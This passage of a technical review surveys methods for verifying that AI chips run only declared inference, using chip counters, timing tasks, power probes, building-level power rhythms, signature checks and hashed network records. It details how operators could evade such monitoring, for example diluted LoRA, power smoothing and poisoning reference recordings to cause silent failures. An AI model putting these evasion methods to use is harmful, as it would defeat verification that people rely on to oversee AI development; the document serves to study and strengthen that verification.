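A verifier can also compare the chip's counters with an outside power meter. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug that measured its total power draw, and compared this with the chip's own readings during 49 workloads. For honest work, each extra watt on the chip's counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, so the counter was accurate when nobody interfered with it. Honest AI and scientific jobs drew 68–80 watts more than the chip reported. Four kinds of disguised training drew 180–230 watts more, because they kept the computer's main processor busy, which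 the chip's counters did not show. This gap would be harder to spot in a building full of other equipment, but a cheat would have to forge readings that agreed with the outside meter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses an external probe instead of the chip's own readings.

### Other ways to question the chip

More detailed counters can support a different claim, about the model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses readings from Nvidia's Nsight Compute, a tool for analyzing individual steps of a computation. The amount of arithmetic in these steps and the data they load depend on the model's dimensions. According to the paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, the method checks whether a model is at least or at most a claimed size. A customer could use it to check whether a cloud service is running a smaller model than promised. The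 tests use claims that are 25% above or below the true size. For the upper limit, they also include attempts to hide a model's size by splitting up its layers.

This evidence bears more on which model is running than on whether the workload is inference, because it concerns the size of a model already in use. It can't distinguish two models with the same dimensions. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. That would rule out continuous monitoring, but perhaps not an occasional check. Wave also relies on readings from inside the chip, so forged readings would defeat it too.

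Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume, more pessimistically, that neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. Instead of reading the counters, the verifier sends the chip a task, checks the answer, and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Three of their four tasks occupy different parts of the processor: a search for a number that solves a puzzle, a long calculation whose steps must run in order, and the multiplication of large matrices. On two Nvidia models, the T4 and the H100, other work on the chip delayed the answers, and larger language models generally caused longer delays.

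In the remaining task, the verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that requires reading it. In a test with 60 gigabytes on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead. A language model with 72 billion weights was too big to fit alongside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

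Each task also burdens honest operators. The processor tasks use power, and the puzzle and the sequential calculation noticeably slowed the language models running beside them. The memory test hardly slowed them, but on an 80-gigabyte H100 it would leave only 20 gigabytes for permitted work. Monfared and colleagues do not report how often their tests would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. They also accept that another chip of the same model could do the task instead, but a verifier looking for hidden training could not ignore that possibility.

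The most important limitation is that the experiments used inference as the competing work. A late answer shows that the chip is doing other work, which may or may not be training. The method could therefore expose a chip that an operator has falsely declared idle, but it can't confirm that a busy chip is only doing inference.

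## Telling training from inference by measuring electric power

An operator that owns its chips can falsify the readings from their counters, but it can't make the chips compute without electricity. If the verifier clamps its own sensor around a power cable and keeps the operator away from it, the operator can change the reading only by changing the work or by putting equipment between the chips and the sensor. Changing the work to disguise training usually makes the training slower or less effective, whereas forging a counter reading does not.

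The verifier has to decide where to put the sensor. A sensor next to a chip picks up individual steps of the computation, but a large data center would need tens of thousands of them. A single meter on the cable that feeds the building covers every chip, but their signals arrive mixed together. Researchers tried both positions in 2026, though they have tested the second only in simulation so far.

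### A probe on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised workloads. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran ten times in each of four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a variant of training in which the chip processes several small batches before it updates the weights. The other 250 recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI activity, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

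A two-stage random forest first detected whether a recording showed AI work, then classified that work as training or inference. It used 30 features, most of which described how the signal was spread across low and high frequencies, and none of which depended on the chip's overall current draw. The forest correctly classified 97% of recordings from models not used to fit it, compared with 55% for labeling every recording "training".

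*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same design with 300 new recordings on the same type of chip. The new forest scored 0.933, compared with 0.955 in the original study, on a measure that gives equal weight to training, inference and other work.

The verifier may not need such a fast probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%. Attackers have used the same sort of signal to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A slower probe presumably reveals less about the model, though nobody has measured how much.

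### Why the optimizer update stands out

During the forward and backward passes, the chip mostly multiplies large matrices, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and its current high. During the optimizer update, the chip does only a few calculations per weight, but it has to fetch the weight, its gradient and usually some running averages from memory, then write the results back. The arithmetic units are idle for most of this time, so the current dips briefly. Inference has a forward pass but no optimizer update, so it lacks this dip.

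The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the inference recordings used the same batches as the training recordings and consisted only of forward passes over existing text. This is essentially prefill, the phase of inference that most resembles training. But the study included no decode, which also spends much of its time waiting for memory. Kimpson's recordings do include decode, and a classifier of the same design fitted to those recordings detected all 188 bursts of training embedded in it. However, Kimpson's model was tiny, with 168 million weights.

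Every training recording in the original study also contained at least one complete update, but a recording of a large run will not always contain one. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drops in power can come more than once a second or tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. A five-second recording could fall between two updates, so a verifier would need to record for longer.

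### Disguises at the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four types of disguise. The detection ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the costs come from four of those models.

| Type of disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught by a classifier that had seen only the other types | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
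| Splitting the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA is hard to catch because the update takes up only about 1% of the recording, while the forest's features describe all five seconds. The added rule looks for the dip itself:

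dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current).

The rule relabels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal at that moment lies below 10,000 cycles per second. The second condition excludes chips that have gone idle, whose signal is mostly high-frequency noise. Diluted LoRA typically produced dips about 0.68 deep, well above the thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47.

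Gargiulo and Kulp set those thresholds so that the rule added no false alarms on their own recordings of undisguised work, but it did add some on recordings they had held back. They also wrote the rule after seeing which disguise defeated the forest, and they did not test it against an operator who knew about it. The 98% figure is therefore less certain than the results for the other three disguises.

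Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their fast probe is much harder to evade than the chip's own counters. That seems likely, but Rahman and Tajdari's 43% for diluted LoRA came from a test in which the evader knew the classifier, which is a harder test than four fixed disguises.

The disguises cut training throughput by 28–69%, so the same training would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

All these results come from a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on chip models it was not trained on, which gives some reason to hope that the pattern carries over, but the probe still needs testing on other hardware. The verifier would also need access to the inside of the machines, and probably inspectors on site to guard the probes.

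### The rhythm of a building

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange gradients in step, so their power draw rises and falls together, and a meter on the building's supply can detect the pattern. Choukse and colleagues, a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured these swings in production. The chips drew close to their maximum rated power while computing and close to idle power while communicating, and most of the swing occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second.

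These swings are large enough to show up on the electric grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. The measurements showed an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second, caused by computing workloads switching between high and low power. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid.

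Chips that answer customers' requests are not synchronized in this way, so the fluctuations in their power draw partly cancel out. If 10,000 chips each fluctuate by 300 watts, their total draw swings by 3 megawatts when they fluctuate in step, but typically by only about 30 kilowatts when they fluctuate independently, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number.

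The training rhythm varies somewhat. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run, and such faults can last from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes alone shift the speed by 1–2% over a day. A detector that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency will miss a rhythm that varies this way.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

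Kimpson, Baker and Graham solved this problem with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their Viterbi tracker, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), splits each five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second and divides each by the frame's median. The logarithm of the result is the frequency's contrast.

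The tracker then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames.

Each move to a neighboring frequency subtracts one point from a path's score, so the best path changes frequency only when the added contrast outweighs the penalty. A training rhythm stays bright from frame to frame, so its path scores high even if the frequency drifts. Random fluctuations from inference may be bright in one frame, but the next bright spot is usually at another frequency, and moving there subtracts many points. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best one without trying them all. If the best path's score exceeds a threshold, the tracker reports training.

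Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from a real data center, so they simulated the power draw. For training, they used the model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which power drops by about 30% in each communication phase. This is a cautious choice, because Choukse and colleagues report larger drops. They had to write their own model of inference power draw, and deliberately made it noisy. The building with a dominant training run and the one without both also contained four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, so the tracker had to pick out the dominant run.

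At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the tracker detected every run with little or moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most drift. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs with slight drift and 23% of runs with moderate drift.

A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low phases of a one-second cycle, and detection falls to 32%. A meter that filters out faster cycles before taking its readings needs about 3.4 readings a second.

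In these simulations, the main run accounted for 90% of the AI work's power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tested runs with a share as low as 20%, and the tracker still raised the alarm every time. But the rest of the power in those tests went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power use has its own rhythms. It is therefore unclear how small a run could be detected if the rest of the power went to serving customers. In a separate test, their other detectors always caught a run that made up half of the load.

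### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested eight types of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all, against a tracker whose workings the operator knew. In 43 settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. Only one type, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid most of the windows, and only in its extreme forms. One form hid 55% of windows and another 73%, without reducing throughput.

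These two forms make the model learn less from the same amount of text. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, with and without the disguise. Matching the result of ordinary training took 267% more computation with the form that hid 55% of windows, and 93% more with the form that hid 73%. Better tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. Nobody knows whether the extra computation would be similar for models thousands of times larger.

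A verifier can also keep watching. To combine the windows from a long run, Kimpson, Baker and Graham compared each score with 5,000 simulated innocent windows. If a fraction p of these scored at least as high, they multiplied a running total by

1 ÷ (2 × √p).

A score that only 1% of innocent windows reach multiplies the total by 5, while a typical innocent score, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. For innocent work these factors average out to about 1, so the total rarely grows large by chance. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which happened three times in 2,000 simulated days of innocent work.

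This test caught every run using the disguise with the 267% penalty within six hours. With the 93% penalty disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the test ran, because they scored so much like innocent work that the running total did not tend to grow.

Some rhythms were also much harder to find than others under this disguise, and the simulation assigned the run's rhythm at random. A well-informed operator with some control over the rhythm would probably escape more than 13% of the time, so the 87% detection rate is optimistic for a treaty between rivals. Even so, an operator has little reason to try this disguise unless the run is very valuable to it, because it would have to nearly double its computation and would still have a fair chance of being caught on the first day.

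### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

The simulations leave out a large battery or capacitor bank between the chips and the meter. It could charge when the chips pause and discharge while they compute, so the meter would show a flat line. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, but training would not slow down.

Operators have an innocent reason to install such equipment, because rhythmic power swings can damage turbines and destabilize power lines. Southern Company, a US utility, limits the rhythmic part of a site's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A 500-megawatt site whose power swung by 30% would far exceed that limit.

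Some kinds of smoothing probably leave the rhythm detectable. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills each pause with throwaway calculations, and Choukse and colleagues built something similar. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated filling the pauses, the tracker still detected every run. Choukse and colleagues also point out that the smoothing built into Nvidia's GB200 chips leaves swings of at least 20% of a chip's rated power.

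Storage is a bigger problem for the verifier. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack whose power supplies store 65 joules per chip. In the company's tests with a language model in training, they largely eliminated the swings in the power drawn from the grid. A rough calculation shows why so little storage is enough. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and 700 watts for 0.3 seconds. Its average is 910 watts, so during the pause it draws 210 watts less than average, and the storage has to absorb

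210 watts × 0.3 seconds = 63 joules.

Ordinary equipment could thus smooth out power swings about as large as those the simulations assume. Deeper or slower swings would need more storage. The verifier can then place the meter between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. When the storage is inside the rack, as in Nvidia's design, the meter has to go there too, and the verifier loses the advantage of using a single meter for the whole building.

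### A rhythm is not proof of training

A regular rhythm in power use shows that many chips are repeating the same cycle together, and training is only one possible reason. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran several detectors, including a random forest, on five simulated loads that train no model. These were a run that discards every update, a computation of gradients alone, a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Every detector labeled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. Real inference could also be mistaken for training if an operator processes large batches of text in step, for example to evaluate a model.

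A better algorithm can't fix this, because no algorithm can distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace. A probe on the chip narrows the possibilities, since it can detect the optimizer update. It would rule out training for the non-AI program and perhaps for the gradient computation, but not for the run that performs each update and then discards it. Power measurements therefore suit a definition of training based on the operations performed, but they give no direct evidence of whether the operator kept the new weights.

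Neither study covered reinforcement learning, where the optimizer update and the rhythm in the building's power draw should both appear only during the learning phases. Nobody has tested this.

The biggest gap is the lack of measurements from real buildings. Measuring a single chip can't fill it, because the rhythm comes mainly from chips waiting for one another. One A100 chip drew about 370 watts during training, and the training cycle changed that by only a few watts. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) has published detailed power recordings of fine-tuning and inference, which should help check the simulated inference in particular. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

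### Training without a common beat

Some newer training methods weaken the rhythm, though not to hide the training. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and combine results only after many steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each group ideally consists of chips in one place with fast connections. Chips within a group still exchange gradients at every step, so each group should keep its own rhythm.

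Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further and lets the groups run at different speeds without waiting for one another. If 16 equal groups run at the same speed but out of step, the building's total power typically swings a quarter as much as when all the chips move together. If their speeds differ as well, the single strong rhythm becomes 16 weak ones, and the tracker follows only one at a time. Small shifts are enough to cause this. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of separate training jobs by a few seconds so their cycles offset one another, again to protect the grid.

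Kimpson, Baker and Graham make no claim about runs that abandon synchronized steps. They simulated one "asynchronous" run, which their detectors caught in 47–100% of traces, but it had a single rhythm that drifted and slipped rather than many separate ones.

Developers may not switch soon. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects them to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training runs over many locations. But the DeepMind team had a different motive, which also applies within one site. When every chip waits for every other, one failure stops them all. In the team's simulations of 2.4 million chips, a single synchronized run spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. Choukse and colleagues also ask developers to make training less synchronous, to reduce strain on the grid.

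If methods like DiLoCo spread, a verifier would need a meter for each group of chips, and so would have to know how the operator has divided them up. A probe on the chip would avoid this problem, because every chip in a DiLoCo run still takes part in ordinary optimizer updates between the rare exchanges among groups.

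## Checking that a chip does only its declared work

A verifier who looks for training has to anticipate how the operator might disguise it. Alternatively, the operator can declare everything a chip will do, and the verifier can record what that work looks like from outside and investigate anything that doesn't match. This also leaves the two sides less to argue about, because they only have to agree on a list of permitted workloads, not on where training begins.

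### The signature check

Scher and Thiergart proposed the method that Kimpson calls the signature check. The operator gives inspectors temporary access to its code. While the chips run a permitted workload, such as a particular Llama model on 128 H100s, the inspectors confirm from the code that nothing else is running and record the power draw or other external measurements as the workload's signature. Afterwards the inspectors no longer see the code and only compare new measurements with the signature. If the two differ, they review the code again to find out whether the operator broke the rules or the signature needs updating.

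Temporary access exposes fewer secrets than permanent access. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's activity to look much the same whether the model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless prompts while the inspectors watch and sensitive ones later. For the same reason, inspectors can't use a matching signature to check the claimed use. The signature would probably also look the same if the answers were going into a training set.

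The signature check is also harder to cheat. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, so an operator could pass a crude test of how busy the chip is by training at half speed. To pass a signature check, the training would have to match the pattern of one specific model's inference.

### The first test

In November 2026, Kimpson tried the method on one H200 chip. A current probe on the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of work at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The recordings also included ordinary training, non-AI programs, and training disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying its timing, padding it, and capping the chip's power.

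Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from those in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. An isolation forest, a standard tool for finding unusual data, then learned what declared work looks like. Each of its 500 trees splits a sample of windows at random values of random features until it has separated them. Typical windows have many near neighbors and take many splits to separate, while an unusual window takes few. The standard score is

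score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ expected number of splits),

so a window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores about 0.71.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling, a little under an hour in total, with no windows from training workloads. Kimpson then set the threshold using separate recordings of decode and idling from another day, about 28 minutes in total. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. The two sets of recordings make up the reference.

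During continuous monitoring, the forest scored a new, overlapping window every second. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, and it ended when none of five consecutive windows did.

The forest flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. All these bursts alternated with inference, and no continuous test covered training that ran alongside it.

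The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. No alarm occurred during decode, but with so little data the upper 95% limit on the true rate is 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was narrow. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The best-hidden run, in which training ran alongside inference without pausing, scored as low as 0.658. Other recordings of the same work could plausibly have put the threshold as high as 0.641. The disguises were not adapted to the detector and did not include diluted LoRA, which had been the hardest for earlier detectors to catch.

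### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on a reference that the verifier has to record on chips whose software the operator controls. Kimpson therefore tested what happens when the reference is wrong. In a loud failure, declared work sets off the alarm, so the verifier can tell there is a problem. In a silent failure, neither hidden training nor declared work sets off the alarm, so the monitor seems to be working.

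| Reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 bursts caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only, in both parts | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 bursts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode only in the fitting recordings, decode and idling in the threshold recordings | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms | Silent |
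| Complete, plus 18 windows of training in the threshold recordings | 0% of the best-hidden run flagged | No added alarms | Silent |
| Complete, plus 50 windows of training in the fitting recordings | 0% of a full fine-tuning run flagged, but 100% of LoRA | No added alarms | Silent |

A monitor can fail obviously even when nobody cheats, for example if the operator declares three workloads and the inspectors record only one. The monitor is useless until they record the other two, but everyone can tell that it isn't working.

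The first silent failure in the table can also happen by accident. A forest that has learned only decode gives idling a high score. If idling makes up half of the threshold recordings, the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786, which is above the scores of almost all the training in the experiment.

An operator could cause the other two deliberately. The threshold is the score that 5% of the threshold windows exceed. Once 18 of the 358 windows are training, or 90 seconds in about half an hour of recording, training fills that top 5% and the threshold rises to training's scores. If the training is instead in the recordings used to fit the forest, the forest scores training as normal. About four minutes of training in those recordings hid a full fine-tuning run, though hiding the run alongside inference took far more, about 60% of the fitting recordings.

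### Protecting the reference

The most important safeguard is for inspectors to witness the recordings and make sure the operator cannot train during them. Kimpson made the recordings personally, so the experiment did not test this step. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how much access inspectors would need. A classifier trained elsewhere could screen the recordings for training, but the classifier from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that had learned to recognize disguises labeled all of the declared prefill as training.

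According to Kimpson, Baker and colleagues would record the signatures of permitted work on the verifier's own chips. The operator could not contaminate such a reference, but signatures recorded on one chip would have to be valid for another, which a test on a single chip can't establish.

Inspectors also need to record reference data on several days. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run.

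The verifier then has to test that the finished monitor raises no alarm on permitted work that inspectors kept out of the reference, and does raise one on known training. A single test run would have exposed the monitor whose threshold had been raised by idling, since it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while a monitor with a complete reference flagged 100%. But the monitor with 18 windows of training in its threshold recordings still flagged over 99% of ordinary training and completely missed the best-hidden run. To catch that kind of failure, the test has to include training that is as well hidden as anything the operator might attempt. So although the forest can be built without examples of disguised training, the verifier needs them to test it, and has to anticipate how an operator might disguise training.

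### What an alarm means

An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. On the test day, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran non-AI programs. Those alarms were correct because the programs were undeclared, but the programs were not training. The forest also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates. A higher score does not make training more likely, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI programs all scored in the same range.

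Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines an anomaly in its safeguards glossary as an unusual condition that might result from diverting nuclear material or misusing equipment. Examples include tampering with cameras and seals and departing from agreed record-keeping practices. Inspectors follow up, and some inconsistencies turn out to have innocent causes. An alarm about an AI workload might likewise result from a software update or a mistake in the operator's declaration. To find out, inspectors would usually have to see what ran, so a false alarm would usually expose some of the information that the method was meant to keep secret.

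### The golden warhead

Arms-control researchers are familiar with the problem of an untrustworthy reference. To verify that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, inspectors have to recognize a warhead without learning how it works. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two approaches. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for general properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they compare the object's radiation with radiation recorded from a reference warhead. Classifiers that detect training resemble the attribute approach, while the signature check is a template approach.

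Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, provided the reference warhead is real. If a country supplies a fake as the reference, later fakes will match it, and the country can keep its real warheads. Yan and Glaser consider this the most fundamental difficulty with templates.

The usual answer is to let the inspectors choose the reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that they visit a random launch site unannounced and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) attributes confidence in this "golden copy" to "situational context". A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

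Inspectors must also make sure that nobody alters the template later. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing it on a punched card as 12 secret numbers that describe the warhead's gamma radiation. The inspection device displays a cryptographic hash of the card and then measures a warhead chosen by the inspectors. If the measurement matches the card, the inspectors accept the card and check at every later inspection that the hash is the same. With the paper's example threshold, random variation in radiation counts would cause a real warhead to be wrongly rejected about once in 1,000 measurements, and differences between warheads of the same type would make this more frequent.

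A verifier of AI chips could use hashes in the same way, but choosing the reference at random would help less because a chip, unlike a warhead, can be running something else a minute after inspectors pick it. A chip that is serving customers may also be training a model, so inspectors have to know everything it runs during the recording. The threshold is also harder to set, because no simple formula gives the normal variation in a chip's current during inference. Kimpson had to estimate that variation from recordings, which gave the operator a second set of data to contaminate.

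The nuclear version is unfinished. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet managed to authenticate a device that hides the secret measurements while showing inspectors the result.

### Many models and changing load

Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit inspections of many items of the same type, while attributes suit items that differ but share some features. The same is probably true of chips. Scher and Thiergart expect a large fraction of AI chips to run a small number of workloads, such as the best current models and the best-value ones. A chip that serves one model for weeks would suit a signature.

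An operator with a varied business would need many more recordings. Twenty models on two types of chip at three levels of demand, with separate recordings of prefill and decode, would need

20 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 240 signatures,

each recorded over several days under inspection, and every new model would add to the list. Some of these might turn out to be so similar that one signature covers them. Kimpson did find that a single forest could accept decode, prefill and idling together, but it flagged all of the prefill when the reference left prefill out. How the cost grows with the number of models remains untested.

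Changing demand is a problem even with one model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains that new prompts cause bursts of prefill, and that in some designs the amount of work depends on the changing mix of requests. If the reference covers only a few of these conditions, a busy period could cause a false alarm. If it covers them all, training that resembles one of them could more easily go undetected, and the margin was already thin with one model.

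The operator could reduce this variation by reserving each chip for one declared model and keeping batches within fixed limits, though this would lose some efficiency. The verifier would also need enough sensors. Kimpson used one probe on one chip, while Scher and Thiergart considered whole clusters, and nobody has tested whether one probe can cover several chips.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs, so an operator could honestly declare some fine-tuning, and the reference would then have to include it. In the experiment, four minutes of fine-tuning in the recordings used for fitting was enough to hide another full fine-tuning run. The signature check therefore works best on chips declared for inference only. Permitted training would have to run on other chips, where the verifier needs a different way to check it.

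## Recording evidence and auditing random samples of it

Power draw and other physical signals are a weak test of claims about which model is running and what it is used for, because two models with the same design produce similar signals. The signals also carry too little detail. Kimpson's detector reduces five seconds of electrical current measurements to 25 numbers, while a busy chip can generate 10,000 tokens in that time.

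A verifier needs records of the chips' inputs and outputs to find out which model ran and what it generated. In the 2026 working paper, Cankaya asks for records that uniquely identify every forward pass, because a verifier could in principle use them to check any rule. In the proposed architecture, simple devices record everything, and the verifier later analyzes a random sample.

### One request through the system

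Suppose the request for a post about a bridge closure reaches a group of a few hundred chips. Every cable between this group and the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. The data travels in small packets, and the tap handles all the packets on a cable as one stream, without trying to pick out the request or its answer.

For each batch of packets, the tap computes a cryptographic hash, a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from a good hash or to find other data that produces it. The hash therefore works as a commitment, meaning the operator can't later replace the recorded data with a more innocent version.

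The hashes leave the tap over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier both receive and store every hash and note when it arrived. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could conceal a message. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends nothing else. It also keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic) and a manifest describing the data behind each hash. The verifier may get a version of the manifest with only general labels, such as "file download".

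A hash rarely corresponds to exactly one answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If another customer's 120-token answer is followed by the 70-token bridge post, the first hash covers that whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the post, and the next hash covers the rest of the post. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to produce both conversations.

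If a hash covers too little text, the verifier could learn the operator's secrets by guessing the text and checking whether its hash matches. If each hash covered one token and the packet contained nothing else unpredictable, about 200,000 guesses would cover a typical model's whole vocabulary. A chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner can compute about 5 × 10^20 hashes a month, enough to guess almost any sequence of up to six tokens if each token has only 1,000 likely successors. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

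The audit can take place days or months later:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the auditing environment, a sealed group of computers inside the operator's data center, over a link that carries data only inwards.
2. The operator enters the plaintext behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest and the settings of the run.
3. The computers hash the plaintext to confirm that it is what the tap recorded, and reassemble the packets into requests and answers.
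4. They re-run the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
5. They check whether the job was inference, whether the model is on the whitelist and, perhaps with an AI model as inspector, whether the answer served a prohibited use.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves. It may consist of only the challenged hashes if nothing is wrong, or the hashes of the suspicious data if something is.

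The verifier can also recheck old records later with better software, so an operator who cheats today has to anticipate what future software will detect. But the operator has to store customers' conversations in the meantime, which conflicts with the customers' privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete such data after a few days if checks find no discrepancies, which would protect customers but give up most of the benefit of later software.

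### Computers that check one another

The auditing environment handles the operator's weights and its customers' conversations, and one government may accuse another of cheating based on its results. Cankaya advises against trying to build a single chip that both sides would trust, though that would be the simplest solution. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

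Each side brings its own computers, and a third party supplies another set. All three sets receive the same data, and a verdict is released only if their results match. To falsify a verdict, a cheater would have to compromise all three sets in the same way. The protection depends on the sets having different suppliers, hardware and software, since a flaw common to all three would defeat it.

Re-running a large model requires fast chips, which are too complex to secure. Cankaya therefore gives each party a small, simple computer that the party can secure. This computer holds the operator's claimed output, sends only the inputs to fast AI chips that nobody needs to trust, and compares their result with the claimed output. Since the fast chips never receive the claimed output, a sabotaged chip can't just repeat it.

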